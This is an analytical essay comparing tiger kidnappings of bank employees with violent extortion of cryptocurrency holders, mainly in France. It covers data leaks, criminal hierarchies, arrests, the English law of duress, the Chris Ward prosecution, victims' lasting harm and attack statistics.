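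In Malaysia, kidnappers seized a South Korean man on 17 April 2026 as he traveled from the resort of Genting Highlands to Kuala Lumpur, and held him for four days in Melaka. They demanded 10 million USDT (about $10 million) from his family, who paid a reported 3 million for his release. The Malaysian authorities then froze and recovered 2.46 million of it and arrested three South Korean suspects. As in the Balland case, the victim was freed and most of the ransom was recovered, in this case all but about $540,000.

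The person forced to pay can be on a different continent from the person attacked. In July 2023, attackers entered a woman's apartment in Élancourt, west of Paris, tied her up and threatened to kill her unless her son, who ran a bitcoin finance company in New York, sent €10 million in cryptocurrency. They left after receiving the equivalent of €30,000. Four defendants will go before a French criminal court, including Bajjou, whom investigators suspect of ordering the attack. He remains presumed innocent in that case, and Laamoudi reported in August 2026 that the court had not set a trial date.

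The payments in Malaysia and Élancourt were far below the demands. People who receive a demand from a distance can bargain, ask for time and talk to the police. The couple in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt could do none of these. But the kidnappers may have started with a figure they never expected to get, and a handful of cases is weak evidence of what families usually pay. Bargaining was also dangerous for the hostage, as Balland's kidnappers responded to a delay by mutilating him.

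### How this differs from robbing a bank

A tiger kidnapping gang has to get money out of a workplace, past its locks, guards and staff. An attacker faces none of these obstacles when the victim can move their own cryptocurrency with a single key. The victim has no employer whose rules could block the payment and no colleagues who might notice that something is wrong.

Banks also make it hard to force a customer to pay by transfer, which Ordekian and colleagues give as one reason why attackers choose cryptocurrency holders over other wealthy people. The network sets no upper limit on a single transaction, and cashing out is easier because there are no consistent worldwide rules. CertiK adds that attackers try to shorten the time the victim has to decide, for example by taking phones and separating family members so that nobody can ask for advice. A bank clerk who questions an unusual payment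 would interrupt this pressure, even without suspecting a crime.

A cryptocurrency transfer of $24 million takes no more people or vehicles than one of $24, and the network usually confirms it within minutes. The Tonbridge robbers, by contrast, had to leave most of the cash behind because their lorry was full.

The tiger kidnappings Synnott described each involved four locations, but the attackers in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt needed only the house. Synnott thought the handover gave the police their best opportunity, but a cryptocurrency transfer doesn't need one. Investigators do get a public record of where the coins went, which they didn't have for the banknotes that left Belfast in a van. But the record doesn't identify who owns an address or stop the owner from sending the coins on.

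Stolen cash and stolen cryptocurrency are both hardest to use when someone can still control them after the theft. Tether could freeze the Balland ransom, much as the Northern Bank could replace its own notes. Robbers don't have this problem with used notes from another bank, or with bitcoin or Monero.

Attackers also have less need for a hostage, because a cryptocurrency holder, unlike a bank employee, can pay in front of them. But if something prevents immediate payment, they face the bank robbers' problem of controlling someone from a distance.

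In the Yonne, southeast of Paris, attackers tied a man to a chair in his home, brought in his partner and their child, beat him and demanded $400,000 in cryptocurrency, according to an April 2026 statement by prosecutors (Tribunal de Paris, 2026). They then discovered that his transfer could not take effect for seven days and that nobody could shorten the delay. They could hardly stay in the house for a week, so they drove away with the woman and the child. The delay turned a home invasion into a kidnapping, because the attackers needed a way to control the man after they left.

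## How attackers choose their target and who carries out the attack

The attackers in the Yonne knew that the man owned cryptocurrency and where he lived, but they evidently did not know that his transfers took seven days. Anyone planning such an attack has to learn who can authorize the action, where to reach that person and, if they want a hostage, whom that person cares about. Bank robbers usually got this information from people close to the target. Attackers of cryptocurrency holders can sometimes buy it from strangers, which affects both whom they attack and whom they send.

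### Why supervisors are at more risk than executives

Supervisors are at more risk of tiger kidnapping than senior managers, according to an IFSEC Insider article that draws on Control Risks. Its examples are counter clerks and office managers, who need regular access to the money to do their jobs. The article says senior managers, whom many people assume to be the targets, are the employees least likely to provide the access a gang needs.

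The likely reason is that high rank doesn't always bring authorization power. A regional director may be able to rewrite a branch's procedures but probably doesn't carry its keys, and would attract attention by asking staff to open the vault at closing time, while an office manager opens it every week. The Belfast gang chose an assistant manager and a junior colleague, and the Dublin gang chose a branch employee. The Tonbridge gang did take the depot's manager, but he worked in the building and the night shift knew him. Control Risks published no count of victims by job, so its finding rests on the judgment of experienced consultants.

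According to the article, gangs consider both a person's access and how much the gang can learn from inside the organization. Their information may come from an employee they have coerced or planted, or from staff who talk too freely about work. The gangs usually come from the area where they rob, which helps them find informers. Few people outside the bank, for example, would have known about the lecture that the Belfast gang told the assistant manager to forget. Such knowledge takes a long time to collect and is useless for robbing any other bank.

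### Public figures, acquaintances and everyone else

In 27 of the 105 attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, the victim was a cryptocurrency professional or a public figure in the field, so the attackers could easily know that the victim held cryptocurrency. In 11, the victim already knew the attacker. A Bitcointalk user who called the idea of armed attacks "absurd" in 2014 was relying on the fact that cryptocurrency holders, unlike banks, can keep quiet about having money.

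That leaves at least 67 attacks in neither group. News articles were inconsistent about how attackers had picked their victims, and the researchers did not guess. The two figures are therefore minimums, and they don't show that most victims were strangers chosen at random. In all 11 attacks that interviewees described, the attackers knew or presumed that the victim owned cryptocurrency. Relatives, friends, partners or business associates took part in five of the 11, compared with about a tenth of the attacks in the news. The interview sample is tiny, but most of those attacks never reached the police, and people may be especially reluctant to report someone close to them, so the news probably understates how often attackers know their victims.

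In 25 of the news cases, victims revealed themselves by arranging a trade in person. In five others, corrupt police officers in India, Ukraine and Nigeria took people to police stations and used false accusations to extort cryptocurrency from them.

The researchers point out that attackers often assume people connected with the cryptocurrency industry are wealthy, so even interviewees who thought their holdings were too small to interest anyone could be targets. A French government report on Vie publique lists cryptocurrency professionals, heads of technology platforms, influencers and content creators among the people criminals now target.

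Such presumptions can be out of date. In September 2026, four masked men held a family near Lens, in northern France, and forced the father to transfer €40,000 in cryptocurrency, according to RTL's *Pas-de-Calais : une famille séquestrée à son domicile* (2026). Rahmoune (2026) reports in *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon* that the attackers were after a former cryptocurrency professional.

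Attackers can also be wrong about who has the money. Fortune (2026) reports that three men tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours on 25 January to get $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from his son. They gave up when they discovered that the son was not a cryptocurrency trader. Because of their mistake, nobody in the family could have ended the attack by paying what the men wanted.

### The French tax files and the Waltio breach

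Attackers need some kind of list to find holders who are not publicly known. Two French cases suggest that criminals have obtained such lists.

Police detained an employee of the tax office in Bobigny, near Paris, on 30 June 2025. IMI Daily's *French Tax Official Sold Cryptocurrency Investor Data to Criminal Networks* reports that investigators found searches for cryptocurrency specialists and investors on her work computer, and that she allegedly sold their data to criminals. Protos' *No release for French tax agent who gave crypto investor details* reports that she had also looked up prison officers, health inspectors, a judge and a billionaire, and received cash deposits and Western Union transfers in return.

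The former French tax agent faces charges of complicity in violence against a public official and criminal conspiracy. Reports of the charges mention only one attack, on a prison officer and his wife in their home, after a dispute about mobile phones found in a cell. Three men reportedly received €800 for it. She admitted giving them information but said she had not known what they would do with it. Prosecutors complained that she would not unlock her phone or name the person she worked for. Her lawyer said she didn't know who was behind the attack. Crowdfund Insider's *Former French Tax Agent Accused of Leaking Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal refused to release her in early January 2026.

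Criminals have used addresses from French tax records to attack people. In December 2026, a court convicted two other tax officials of supplying addresses to the DZ Mafia, a drug-trafficking network (Hesse, 2026, *Deux agents des impôts condamnés pour avoir fourni des adresses*). Without the officials' knowledge, criminals had used the addresses to assault prison staff or set fire to their homes. But these victims, too, were prison staff, not cryptocurrency holders.

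The second case is Waltio, a French company whose software calculates customers' tax on cryptocurrency gains. On 21 January 2026, hackers who had accessed some of its data tried to extort money from it. Its chief executive told DL News that the company chose not to respond to them (DL News' *Hackers extort French crypto company Waltio after pinching data from 50,000 users*). ForkLog, citing Le Parisien, reports that a group called Shiny Hunters had stolen data from 50,000 of about 150,000 accounts.

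*French Police Probe Waltio Data Breach as France Warns of Crypto Kidnappings* (Spirkovski) reports that, according to Waltio, the hackers obtained email addresses and summaries of 2024 tax reports, but no passwords or wallet addresses. If so, the files indicated roughly how much a customer owned but not where they lived. The data may have been circulating for weeks by then. Brinztech, a company that monitors criminal marketplaces, had seen the details of about 5,000 French crypto holders on sale on 24 December. Asianet Newsable, citing Forbes, reports that Waltio's database was on sale before the company knew of the breach.

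### Whether the leaks drove the French wave

According to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026), Chainalysis, a company that analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, considers this compromised data the most likely cause of the recent French attacks. Its evidence is that attacks in France rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to about 4.6 in the first half of 2026, and that they accelerated after the authorities made the tax case public and Waltio disclosed its breach, both in January 2026.

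The first of those dates is wrong, or at least misleading. Olejnik notes that journalists were already covering the tax case in July 2025. By January 2026 the official had been in detention for six months and could hardly have been supplying new files. Anyone who had bought earlier files, though, could still have used or resold them.

The Waltio breach fits the timing better, particularly if the data was on sale in December. On 8 January, five men held a couple and their three children near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get a cryptocurrency access code, according to Loupia (2026), in *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*. Waltio announced the breach two weeks later, so news of it cannot have inspired that attack. The attackers might have had the stolen data or found the family some other way.

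There is better evidence that leaks lead to violence in general. Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2026), the French government's service for victims of cybercrime, links the use of leaked data to the kidnapping and torture of cryptocurrency holders and their relatives. It also describes burglaries, and visits from criminals posing as police, at the homes of French Shooting Federation members after data leaks.

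But this doesn't explain why the attacks became so much more frequent in 2026. Publicity is one alternative explanation. The Balland kidnapping and the abduction in Paris that May were international news, and readers learned that kidnappers were demanding millions from cryptocurrency holders. By Chainalysis's own count, French attacks had already jumped from a handful to 19 in 2025, before the Waltio breach. Copycats could have continued that rise without new data on holders. Reports that hackers had a list of 50,000 holders may also have encouraged people who never saw the list.

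Chainalysis also describes the French wave as more "indiscriminate" than earlier attacks, and says this is why a smaller share of attempts now succeeds. This fits poorly with its theory, since gangs with accurate tax files should choose their victims better than before. The two claims are compatible if the files cover many people and most of them have little to steal, because a gang using the files would attack more people and get less from each. Chainalysis also treats the 93% share of local residents among French victims as a sign of reconnaissance, but most people in France at any given moment live there, so the figure is weak evidence of how attackers found them.

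Other leaked data was available besides the Waltio files. The same month, Ledger disclosed that customer data had leaked through a payment processor. According to a parliamentary question (Lorho, in *Vol de données à la Direction générale des finances publiques*), the tax administration revealed in February that there had been unauthorized access to the records of 1.2 million bank accounts, including holders' names and addresses. In April, a hacker offered between 12 and 18 million lines of data from the agency that issues identity documents. The Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that police had detained a 15-year-old suspected of contributing to that leak. Hackers who stole tax data in August told Agence France-Presse that they had sold it, but IsraelValley's *Cyberattaques du fisc. Les pirates risquent 7 de prison* (2026) describes this claim as impossible to verify.

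The rise began in January, so the later leaks cannot have caused it. CertiK recorded fewer attacks worldwide in May and June than in the same months of 2025, though there should have been more after April if available data were enough to produce attacks. CertiK says its data cannot establish what caused the attacks or how often attackers use information from insiders.

It is also unclear whether an earlier leak led to more attacks. In 2020, hundreds of thousands of Ledger customers' records appeared online, many with addresses and phone numbers, and 2021 had the most attacks in Ordekian and colleagues' data. But the researchers associate that peak with a record bitcoin price and the end of pandemic lockdowns, and leave the effect of data breaches to future work.

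Investigators could test Chainalysis's claim by comparing the victims with the stolen files. It would be strongly supported if Waltio's customers were much more common among the victims than among French crypto holders in general. The evidence The Block reports is mostly about timing. The leaks probably helped some attackers find people they would otherwise have missed, but it is too early to say they caused most of the increase.

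### The dispute over identity checks

Exchanges keep some of the most sensitive lists of cryptocurrency holders because governments require it. Under "know your customer" rules, which are meant to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, an exchange has to verify who its customers are, usually by collecting identity documents and home addresses.

One of the people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed said that exchanges' identity checks create "a shopping list for criminals". Another objected to handing over a driving license to buy something worth $10. All ten interviewees had gone through these checks, and half knew of a specific breach at an exchange they used. crypto.news (2026) reports a commentator's view that records from such checks are behind the French attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Sound Crypto Policy Requires Privacy Protections Front and Center* suggests that a country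 that wants to attract the crypto industry may also have to rethink how it keeps tax information private.

Exchange records can help the police because an exchange that has checked its customers may be able to supply the name that the public ledger lacks. Chainalysis found that some attackers send stolen coins straight to an exchange without trying to hide them. Citing the New York Times, Belfiore (2026) reports in *Crypto et police : Binance protège-t-elle un petit trop les comptes suspects ?* that investigators in Europe and the United States say their work has become harder since April 2025, when the exchange Binance changed how it cooperates with them. Some requests now have to go through the authorities in the United Arab Emirates.

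A company that responds quickly to official requests for customer data may end up giving it to a criminal. *Revolut piégée par des escrocs* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the online bank Revolut confirmed in September 2026 that it had given sensitive customer data to a fraudster posing as a government agency. But a company that insists on formal procedures may keep the police waiting while a gang is holding someone.

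Neither of the French cases involved an exchange's identity checks, although both are often used as arguments against such checks. The Bobigny official allegedly searched tax records, and Waltio's customers had signed up for help with their tax returns. The cases are a better argument for worrying about tax data, and there will soon be more of it. Since 1 January 2026, a European Union directive known as DAC8 has required cryptocurrency companies to report customers' transactions to tax authorities, which share them across the union. Olejnik lists the new rules among the risks to holders but still thinks it natural for governments to want to trace the money.

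Ordekian and colleagues recommend that governments either reconsider the identity rules or hold companies to higher security standards. The second option seems more realistic and suits the tax case well. CertiK recommends auditing insiders' access to sensitive records and investigating abnormal searches. Such an audit should find an official whose alleged searches ranged from cryptocurrency investors to prison officers and a judge.

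### Organizers, coordinators and hired crews

Tiger kidnapping gangs also divided up the work. IFSEC Insider reports that they ranged from three to 20 people, with different members responsible for vehicles, firearms and places to hold hostages. This made it hard for prosecutors to establish who had done what. Groups were also common in the 2024 study of wrench attacks, where lone offenders attacked only 15 of the 115 victims counted. Ordekian and colleagues declined to say how many of the groups were organized crime, because they think people often exaggerate its role in technology-related offences.

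More recent investigations do describe a hierarchy. According to CertiK, organizers choose the target, obtain the data and control the laundering, and often leave local coordinators to recruit people and arrange vehicles. The crews who carry out the attack are often young men hired for a fixed fee through messaging apps or local criminal contacts. Some take part only because somebody has threatened to hurt them or their relatives, much as the crews threaten victims.

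The organizer can be far from the attack. French police have linked the rise in attacks to networks abroad, according to CoinGeek. Police arrested Badiss Mohamed Bajjou, whom a Moroccan court convicted over the Balland kidnapping, in Tangier. Other alleged organizers were in prison.

On 10 March 2026, a cryptocurrency holder in the Essonne, south of Paris, surprised two masked people trying to force his door open with explosives. They fled, but gendarmes identified their car and stopped it six hours later in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. Two teenagers and an adult were inside (Bayard, 2026, *Crypto : la France neutralise un réseau criminel spécialisé dans le kidnapping*). During questioning, investigators linked all three to another case in which attackers had held a cryptocurrency investor captive, and concluded that the three had been working for someone else.

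Six months later, between 8 and 11 September, police arrested three men who had allegedly directed the attacks from their prison cells through social media, and a woman outside prison who had allegedly helped them (Loupia (2026), in *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*). They are accused of conspiracy and organized extortion.

These crews also travel further than the bank robbers, who usually worked close to home. Seven people were in custody in November over the January attack near Le Mans, and Loupia describes only one as coming from the area. Fortune reports that police looking for the kidnappers of an influencer arrested five suspects, aged 16 to 42, far from the scene and in different parts of France. A crew that receives a name and address from an organizer doesn't need years of local knowledge. It also can't easily check whether the information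 is right, which may explain how three men could spend 16 hours torturing the father of someone who isn't a cryptocurrency trader.

Organizers lose little when an attack fails because the crew takes most of the risk of arrest. CertiK argues that an attack can be worth attempting even if it fails, provided the possible payout is large enough and others bear the danger. The reported €800 for the attack on the prison officer suggests how cheaply violence can be bought, although the motive was revenge, not robbery. Fraudsters outside cryptocurrency also hire "field" teams. Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr describes some who subcontract the collection of victims' bank cards to fake couriers. An organizer who never meets the crew needs little more than money, information and a way to send messages, which is one reason to ask whether an AI system could ever fill that role.

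### What the arrests changed

French authorities had made about 200 arrests by mid-2026, and The Block reports that 88 people faced charges and 75 were in pretrial detention. CertiK says several dozen of those arrested were minors, and RTL's *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts* says more than ten of the 88 people charged were minors. crypto.news had already given the figure of 88 for April, so it may have been out of date by the summer. That figure covered 12 cases, or about seven people per case.

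CertiK found no reduction in attacks after Bajjou's arrest in June 2025. Its count of verified attacks in France rose from 10 in the first half of 2025 to 33 in the first half of 2026. There might have been even more if he had remained free, but other organizers were evidently able to find targets and hire crews without him.

The alleged prison ring suggests that imprisoning organizers may not stop them from arranging attacks. These organizers never needed to go to the victim's house, so prison would have to cut them off from their phones and from helpers outside. RTL reported the attack near Lens nine days after the last of the September arrests. Nothing in the reports connects it with the ring, so a different group probably carried it out.

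The fall in attacks in May and June 2026 is the best sign that policing may have helped, though CertiK suggests that better security and delays in reporting could also explain it. The decline came almost a year after Bajjou's arrest and several months before police reached the alleged organizers in prison. If arrests contributed, the detention of dozens of crew members that spring is a more likely reason than the capture of any one organizer.

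## Threats to relatives, and how the law treats acts done under duress

RTL reports that the men who attacked the family near Lens in September 2026 broke in at about four on a Sunday morning and held a couple and their two children. Because his family was there, the father was deciding how much violence all four of them should risk to keep his €40,000, not just how much he would risk himself.

Attackers increasingly target relatives to put pressure on cryptocurrency holders. By early 2026, they went after a relative or acquaintance instead of the holder in about 25% to 30% of cases, up from almost none in 2021, according to Chainalysis figures published by The Block. In France the share was over 40%, a figure Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* also gives for the first half of 2026. Chainalysis counted 30 French cases in that period, so at least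 13 targeted a relative or acquaintance.

Much of the worldwide increase may have occurred in France. CertiK, which counts cases differently, placed 33 of the 52 attacks it verified in that half-year there. If Chainalysis's cases are similarly distributed, French attacks on relatives would make up about a quarter of the world total, leaving few such attacks elsewhere.

The figures probably miss many threats to relatives, because they cover only attacks on a family member instead of the holder. This can exclude cases like the one near Lens, where the attackers had both in the same house. In April 2026, armed intruders in northwest France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000. Whether that counts as an attack on relatives depends on who owned the coins.

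### Why people give in

CertiK believes that a holder may at first put the money ahead of their own safety, but that most will abandon their security procedures once they think a loved one is in immediate danger. It doesn't say how many victims did so, but the claim is plausible because a threat to a relative weakens most reasons for refusing.

Some people risk their own lives to protect property or on principle, and others often admire them for it. But someone who refuses while a gang is holding their child is risking the child's life without the child's consent. Similarly, the assistant manager in Belfast could not ask his wife whether she wanted him to refuse.

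Loyalty to an employer also does little to help people resist such threats. Bank employees have a duty to look after the bank's money, but hardly anyone thinks they should let a husband or wife die for it, and the bank can survive the loss. The Dublin employees seem to have thought the same about a colleague's family. Cryptocurrency holders have a better reason to resist because they would lose their own savings, but they too would lose only money.

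The choice is harder if the protected action could kill people. An employee who would open a vault for robbers might refuse to help someone commit murder. But relying on that refusal would be unwise, because the IRA coerced drivers into delivering proxy bombs to military targets.

Attackers also leave their victims little time to think, as in the 40-minute attack near Le Mans. But the Belfast gang coerced an assistant manager who had most of a day to think. He could not safely ask anyone for advice or find out whether the gang would carry out its threats. He may also have been unable to think clearly. IFSEC Insider reports that gangs planning a robbery for the next day deprive the employee of sleep to make them cooperate.

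According to the same article, tiger kidnappers often carry guns, but there is little evidence that they fire them, and they don't usually kill their victims. In most successful robberies, though, the employee did as the gang said, so we can learn little from them about what happens to hostages when somebody refuses. Some kidnappers do hurt their hostages to get paid, as David Balland's kidnappers did.

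### The defence of duress in England and Wales

Suppose robbers hold a bank employee's husband overnight and send her to work in the morning to empty the vault. She could be charged with theft because she knowingly takes her employer's money without permission, but in England and Wales she could plead duress. *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, explains that the question is whether the law can excuse what she did, not whether she was right to do it.

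The leading case, *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), also involved a safe and a threat to a family. Aytach Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He admitted forcing his way into a house with a knife in January 2000 and trying to steal the contents of a safe. He said the woman's boyfriend, who had talked of committing murders, had threatened to harm him and his family unless he did it, and had sent along a man who said he had a gun. The jury convicted Hasan, and the judge sentenced him to nine years. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored it.

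The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a guide for judges on what to tell juries, sets out the test from that case. The College updated the guide in March 2026.

**A threat of death or serious injury.** The employee must reasonably have believed that someone was threatening to kill or seriously injure a person. A threat of serious psychological injury or false imprisonment is not enough. If the robbers had threatened only to keep her husband locked up, she would have no defence on that threat alone, although she could reasonably fear worse from men with guns.

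An employee can rely on duress even if she was wrong about the danger, for example because robbers tricked her into believing that they held a hostage. At Hasan's trial, the judge asked the jury whether Hasan had "genuinely" believed the threats, rightly or wrongly. Since the House of Lords' decision in his case, the belief has had to be reasonable as well as genuine.

Duress can be based on a threat to the employee herself, her immediate family or a person for whom she might reasonably feel responsible. Her husband clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether her colleagues could plead duress if they helped her, as the Dublin employees helped their coworker. They might argue that they were responsible for the hostage because he could die if they refused, but a court might not accept that they were responsible for a colleague's husband.

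**No safe way out.** She must reasonably have believed that the robbers would carry out the threat immediately or almost immediately if she disobeyed, and she must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. Lord Bingham said in *Hasan* that if a defendant doesn't expect the threat to be carried out that quickly, there may be little doubt that they could have gone to the police. In *R v Batchelor* (2013), the judge refused to let the jury consider duress because the defendant could have gone to the police at any time in two and a half years.

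This is the hardest part of the test for a victim of tiger kidnapping. The employee has only hours, but she spends them among colleagues and telephones, with no robber beside her, so a prosecutor could ask why she didn't call the police. She could answer that a call would not have made her husband safe, because nobody knew where he was and the gang might have hurt him at the first sign of police. The prosecution would have to show that she had a reasonable opportunity to make the threat ineffective, and a jury may well decide that the chance to make a call with such uncertain results doesn't count.

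For a defence of duress to succeed, the threat must be a direct cause of the crime, though not necessarily the only one. The person making the threat must also have told the defendant to commit that particular crime. In *R v Cole*, a man robbed several building societies to repay a loan shark who had threatened him and his girlfriend. The Court of Appeal rejected his defence because the loan shark had demanded the money without telling him to commit a crime to get it.

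The wording of a kidnapper's demand can therefore affect whether the employee has a defence. If the gang tells her to empty the vault, she can plead duress, but if it demands a ransom of £1 million and she decides to take the money from the vault, she may have no defence, even though her husband is in the same danger.

**Ordinary firmness.** The defence requires that a sober person of reasonable firmness, with the employee's age, sex and character, would have been driven to do the same. The jury may be able to consider a serious physical disability or a recognized mental illness, but not timidity. The judge at Hasan's trial told the jurors that they did not have to imagine a saint. Most people would probably empty a vault to save their spouse, so the employee should have little trouble meeting this requirement.

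Even if she meets all these conditions, she loses the defence if she voluntarily became involved in crime when she knew, or should have known, that somebody might force her to commit an offence. Hasan had associated with the people he said threatened him. The same rule could apply to an employee who sells information to a gang, tries to back out and is then threatened, even if the threat is real.

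The employee must provide some evidence of duress, and the prosecution must then disprove at least one part of the defence beyond reasonable doubt. On these facts she would have a strong case, unless the prosecution could show she had been working with the gang.

### Why duress is no defence to murder

Duress does not excuse murder. The House of Lords decided in *R v Howe* (1987) that this applies both to the person who kills and to anyone who helps, and *R v Gotts* later extended the rule to attempted murder. The main argument for the rule is that nobody is entitled to save themselves or their family by sacrificing an innocent person. The argument against it is that few people could be brave enough to comply if someone threatened to kill their child.

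The limits of the duress defence are not entirely consistent. A person can plead duress to a charge of conspiracy to murder, but not to murder itself. The Judicial College also suggests that a jury considering manslaughter as an alternative to murder should convict of manslaughter only if it is sure the defendant was not under duress.

If an approver knowingly lets attackers use an AI system to kill people and is charged with murder, a threat to the approver's family will be no defence. This rule probably wouldn't make many people refuse, because a parent who expects a child to die within the hour is unlikely to be thinking about a trial that may never happen.

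### Whether a coerced signature binds anyone

Whether the employee committed a crime is a separate question from whether her consent has legal effect. In English contract law, an agreement that someone signs because of a threat of violence is generally "voidable", which means that it stands until the victim rejects it. If robbers force a woman to sign away her house, she can ask a court to cancel the transfer, and the house will still exist to be returned.

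Invalidating an act done under duress is much less useful once the act has taken effect and nobody can reverse it. A cryptocurrency network checks whether a signature matches the key, not whether the person signing was willing. A judge could rule the victim's consent invalid, but the coins would stay where they were unless someone with control over them, as Tether had over the Balland ransom, obeyed the ruling.

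The same problem arises if someone uses threats to make an approver let an AI system delete the only copy of some records or publish a secret. A court may later decide that the consent was invalid, which could help settle who should pay for the damage, but the records would still be gone and the secret still public. To prevent the harm, someone would have to notice the coercion before the action took effect.

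### The prosecution of Chris Ward

Chris Ward was one of the two employees who emptied the Northern Bank's vault in December 2004. The bank put him on sick leave during the police investigation. The police arrested him in November 2005. According to Crime+Investigation, he denied the charges at a ten-minute hearing that December and accused the police of bugging him to try to frame him. He remained in custody until early January.

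Prosecutors withdrew charges against two other men, leaving Ward the only person still facing trial. His solicitor said there was no evidence against him except that he was the employee who had moved the money, according to Magill's *'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery*. But the prosecution said he had manipulated the staff rota so that he would be working late on the day of the robbery.

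Ward's trial opened on 9 September 2008, before a judge without a jury. Reuters' *Belfast man walks free in 27 million pound bank heist case* reports that observers expected it to last eight weeks. It collapsed after a month because of differences over the rota evidence. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast* reports that the prosecutor called the rota fundamental, because the prosecution had relied on it when asking the court to draw inferences from other parts of the case. The judge called the decision to offer no more evidence "fully justified and proper" and found Ward not guilty on all three counts.

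The rota mattered so much because most of what Ward did that day could have been done by either a coerced employee or an accomplice. The assistant manager had helped load the same van, but he gave evidence at the trial as a victim.

By then the bank had sacked Ward after more than five years' service (Slugger O'Toole, *Northern Bank robbery trial collapses*, 2008). He had maintained his innocence throughout the trial (The Independent, *Man cleared of £26.5m bank robbery*, 2008). His solicitor said the acquittal had vindicated him almost three years after he was first charged (RTÉ, *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery*), and demanded an apology from the chief constable and the prosecution service (IrishCentral). Ward was considering legal action (Irish Examiner, *Man cleared of Northern Bank raid may sue*).

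The police had good reason to investigate him. The gang knew a great deal about the bank and its staff, and the Tonbridge robbers had an insider at the depot. Camera footage can't show whether an employee loading money into a van is willing. The things an innocent employee does to keep a hostage alive, such as staying calm and telling nobody, are also what an accomplice would do. Coerced employees are therefore likely to come under suspicion even when investigators are careful.

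### Lasting harm and reasons to keep quiet

Many victims of tiger kidnapping need long-term counseling or never return to work, according to IFSEC Insider. It says they commonly report panic attacks and agoraphobia, a fear of places or situations that would be hard to escape. The article gives no figures and cites no clinical study, so it can't show how common these problems are or how long they last. Its account is consistent with the assistant manager's testimony that the robbery was still affecting him and his wife nearly four years later.

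Ward said he was still afraid after the gang had gone. The robbers had known where he lived and the names of his family, and he wondered in the street, "Is someone watching me?" A gang will still know who an employee's relatives are after the employee changes jobs.

CertiK lists similar effects on cryptocurrency holders. Some have to pay for medical treatment, move house or improve their security, and some withdraw from public life. CertiK suggests that for company founders these costs may exceed the value of the stolen coins. It gives no figures for them, and as a security company it has an interest in presenting the danger as serious.

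Neither account separates the effects of the attack from the effects of what followed. A bank employee may have to cope with the memory of captivity, with having helped to rob their employer, and with months of police questioning. Ward went through all of these, as well as a trial. Measuring how much harm each one does would require research that followed victims over several years.

IFSEC Insider says a robbery also leads to internal and external investigations into whether the employer protected its staff, often involving trade unions or lawyers. Insurers may contest a claim if they can show that the business didn't take reasonable precautions. But an employer accused of poor security might prefer to find that an employee broke the rules.

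All this gives victims reasons to say nothing. CertiK lists fear of retaliation, damage to their reputation, questions about tax and doubts that the police will act. CryptoSlate's *IRL crypto threats* (2026) also cites fear of retaliation, and adds trauma. Neither lists fear of becoming a suspect, and no direct evidence shows how many people stay silent because of it. But Ward's case makes it a reasonable fear for an employee who has carried out a crime under threat.

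A bank will soon notice that its vault is empty, so an employee can't keep a robbery secret for long. Fear of suspicion is more likely to delay a report, or to stop an employee from mentioning an earlier threat that came to nothing. This fear could do more damage where a coerced act leaves no obvious loss. If an approver gives one improper approval under threat and nobody notices, the approver may keep quiet, and the attackers can then return and threaten to reveal the approval.

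An employer could promise beforehand to support anyone who reports coercion, which might persuade an approver to report the first threat before the attackers could use it for blackmail. But the employer can't guarantee that the police will believe the approver, and a dishonest employee could try to exploit the promise.

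## How often these attacks happen and how often they succeed

Any count of these attacks will be too low if victims don't report them. Counts can also differ because people disagree about which events to include.

### Tiger kidnappings in Ireland and Britain

The Garda Síochána, the Republic of Ireland's police force, recorded 13 tiger kidnappings in five years: one in 2005, two in 2006, three in 2007, one in 2008 and six in 2009. A minister gave these figures to the Oireachtas (2010), the Irish parliament, and reported two more cases so far that year. With numbers this small, one or two active gangs could account for the whole increase in 2009.

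A politician claimed in 2009 that there was almost one tiger kidnapping a week, or about fifty a year. The politician may have extrapolated from a few bad weeks, or counted attempts and robberies that the Garda recorded as something else. But the definition would have to be much broader to raise the count from six to fifty.

Synnott identified 70 cases on the island, 47 in Northern Ireland and 23 in the Republic. The rule requiring four separate locations reduced these to 51. The 23 cases in the Republic exceed the Garda's 13, perhaps because Synnott was still working on the thesis in 2013 and could include later years. Northern Ireland had twice as many cases as the Republic with less than half the population. That fits Synnott's view that former paramilitaries carried out many of the northern robberies. But the crime had no official category, so the difference may instead be due to one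 police force searching its files more thoroughly.

Reported cases of "actual" tiger kidnapping in the United Kingdom rose from seven in 2001 to 20 in 2006, an increase of 186%, which IFSEC Insider wrongly gives as 100%. The same article describes gangs moving away from the fake hostage-takings of the 1990s. If "actual" means that the gang really held somebody, the count could have risen without any increase in robberies, because gangs that used to bluff had started taking hostages.

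Nobody seems to have published a success rate for tiger kidnapping. The Garda has a policy of not disclosing how much money robbers took, so its figures don't show how many of the 13 gangs left with nothing. A success rate would also depend on when an attempt is considered to begin. Tiger kidnapping rarely works if gangs that give up while still watching the employee count as failures, but it may work quite often once a gang has a hostage.

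### Three counts of wrench attacks

For the first half of 2026, CertiK counted 52 wrench attacks worldwide and Chainalysis counted 46. The French interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, reported 77 in France alone.

CertiK includes an attack only if it is public and well supported by evidence such as a police statement, a court document, reputable news coverage or the victim's public account. Chainalysis also relies on publicly known cases. The minister's figure came from the authorities' records, including attempts and cases that never reached the newspapers. CertiK found 33 attacks in France and Chainalysis found 30, each about two-fifths of the minister's figure.

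Police records are incomplete too. Victims had reported only two of the 11 attacks that Ordekian and colleagues heard about in interviews. The true French total is therefore probably well above 77, but the sample is far too small to estimate how far above.

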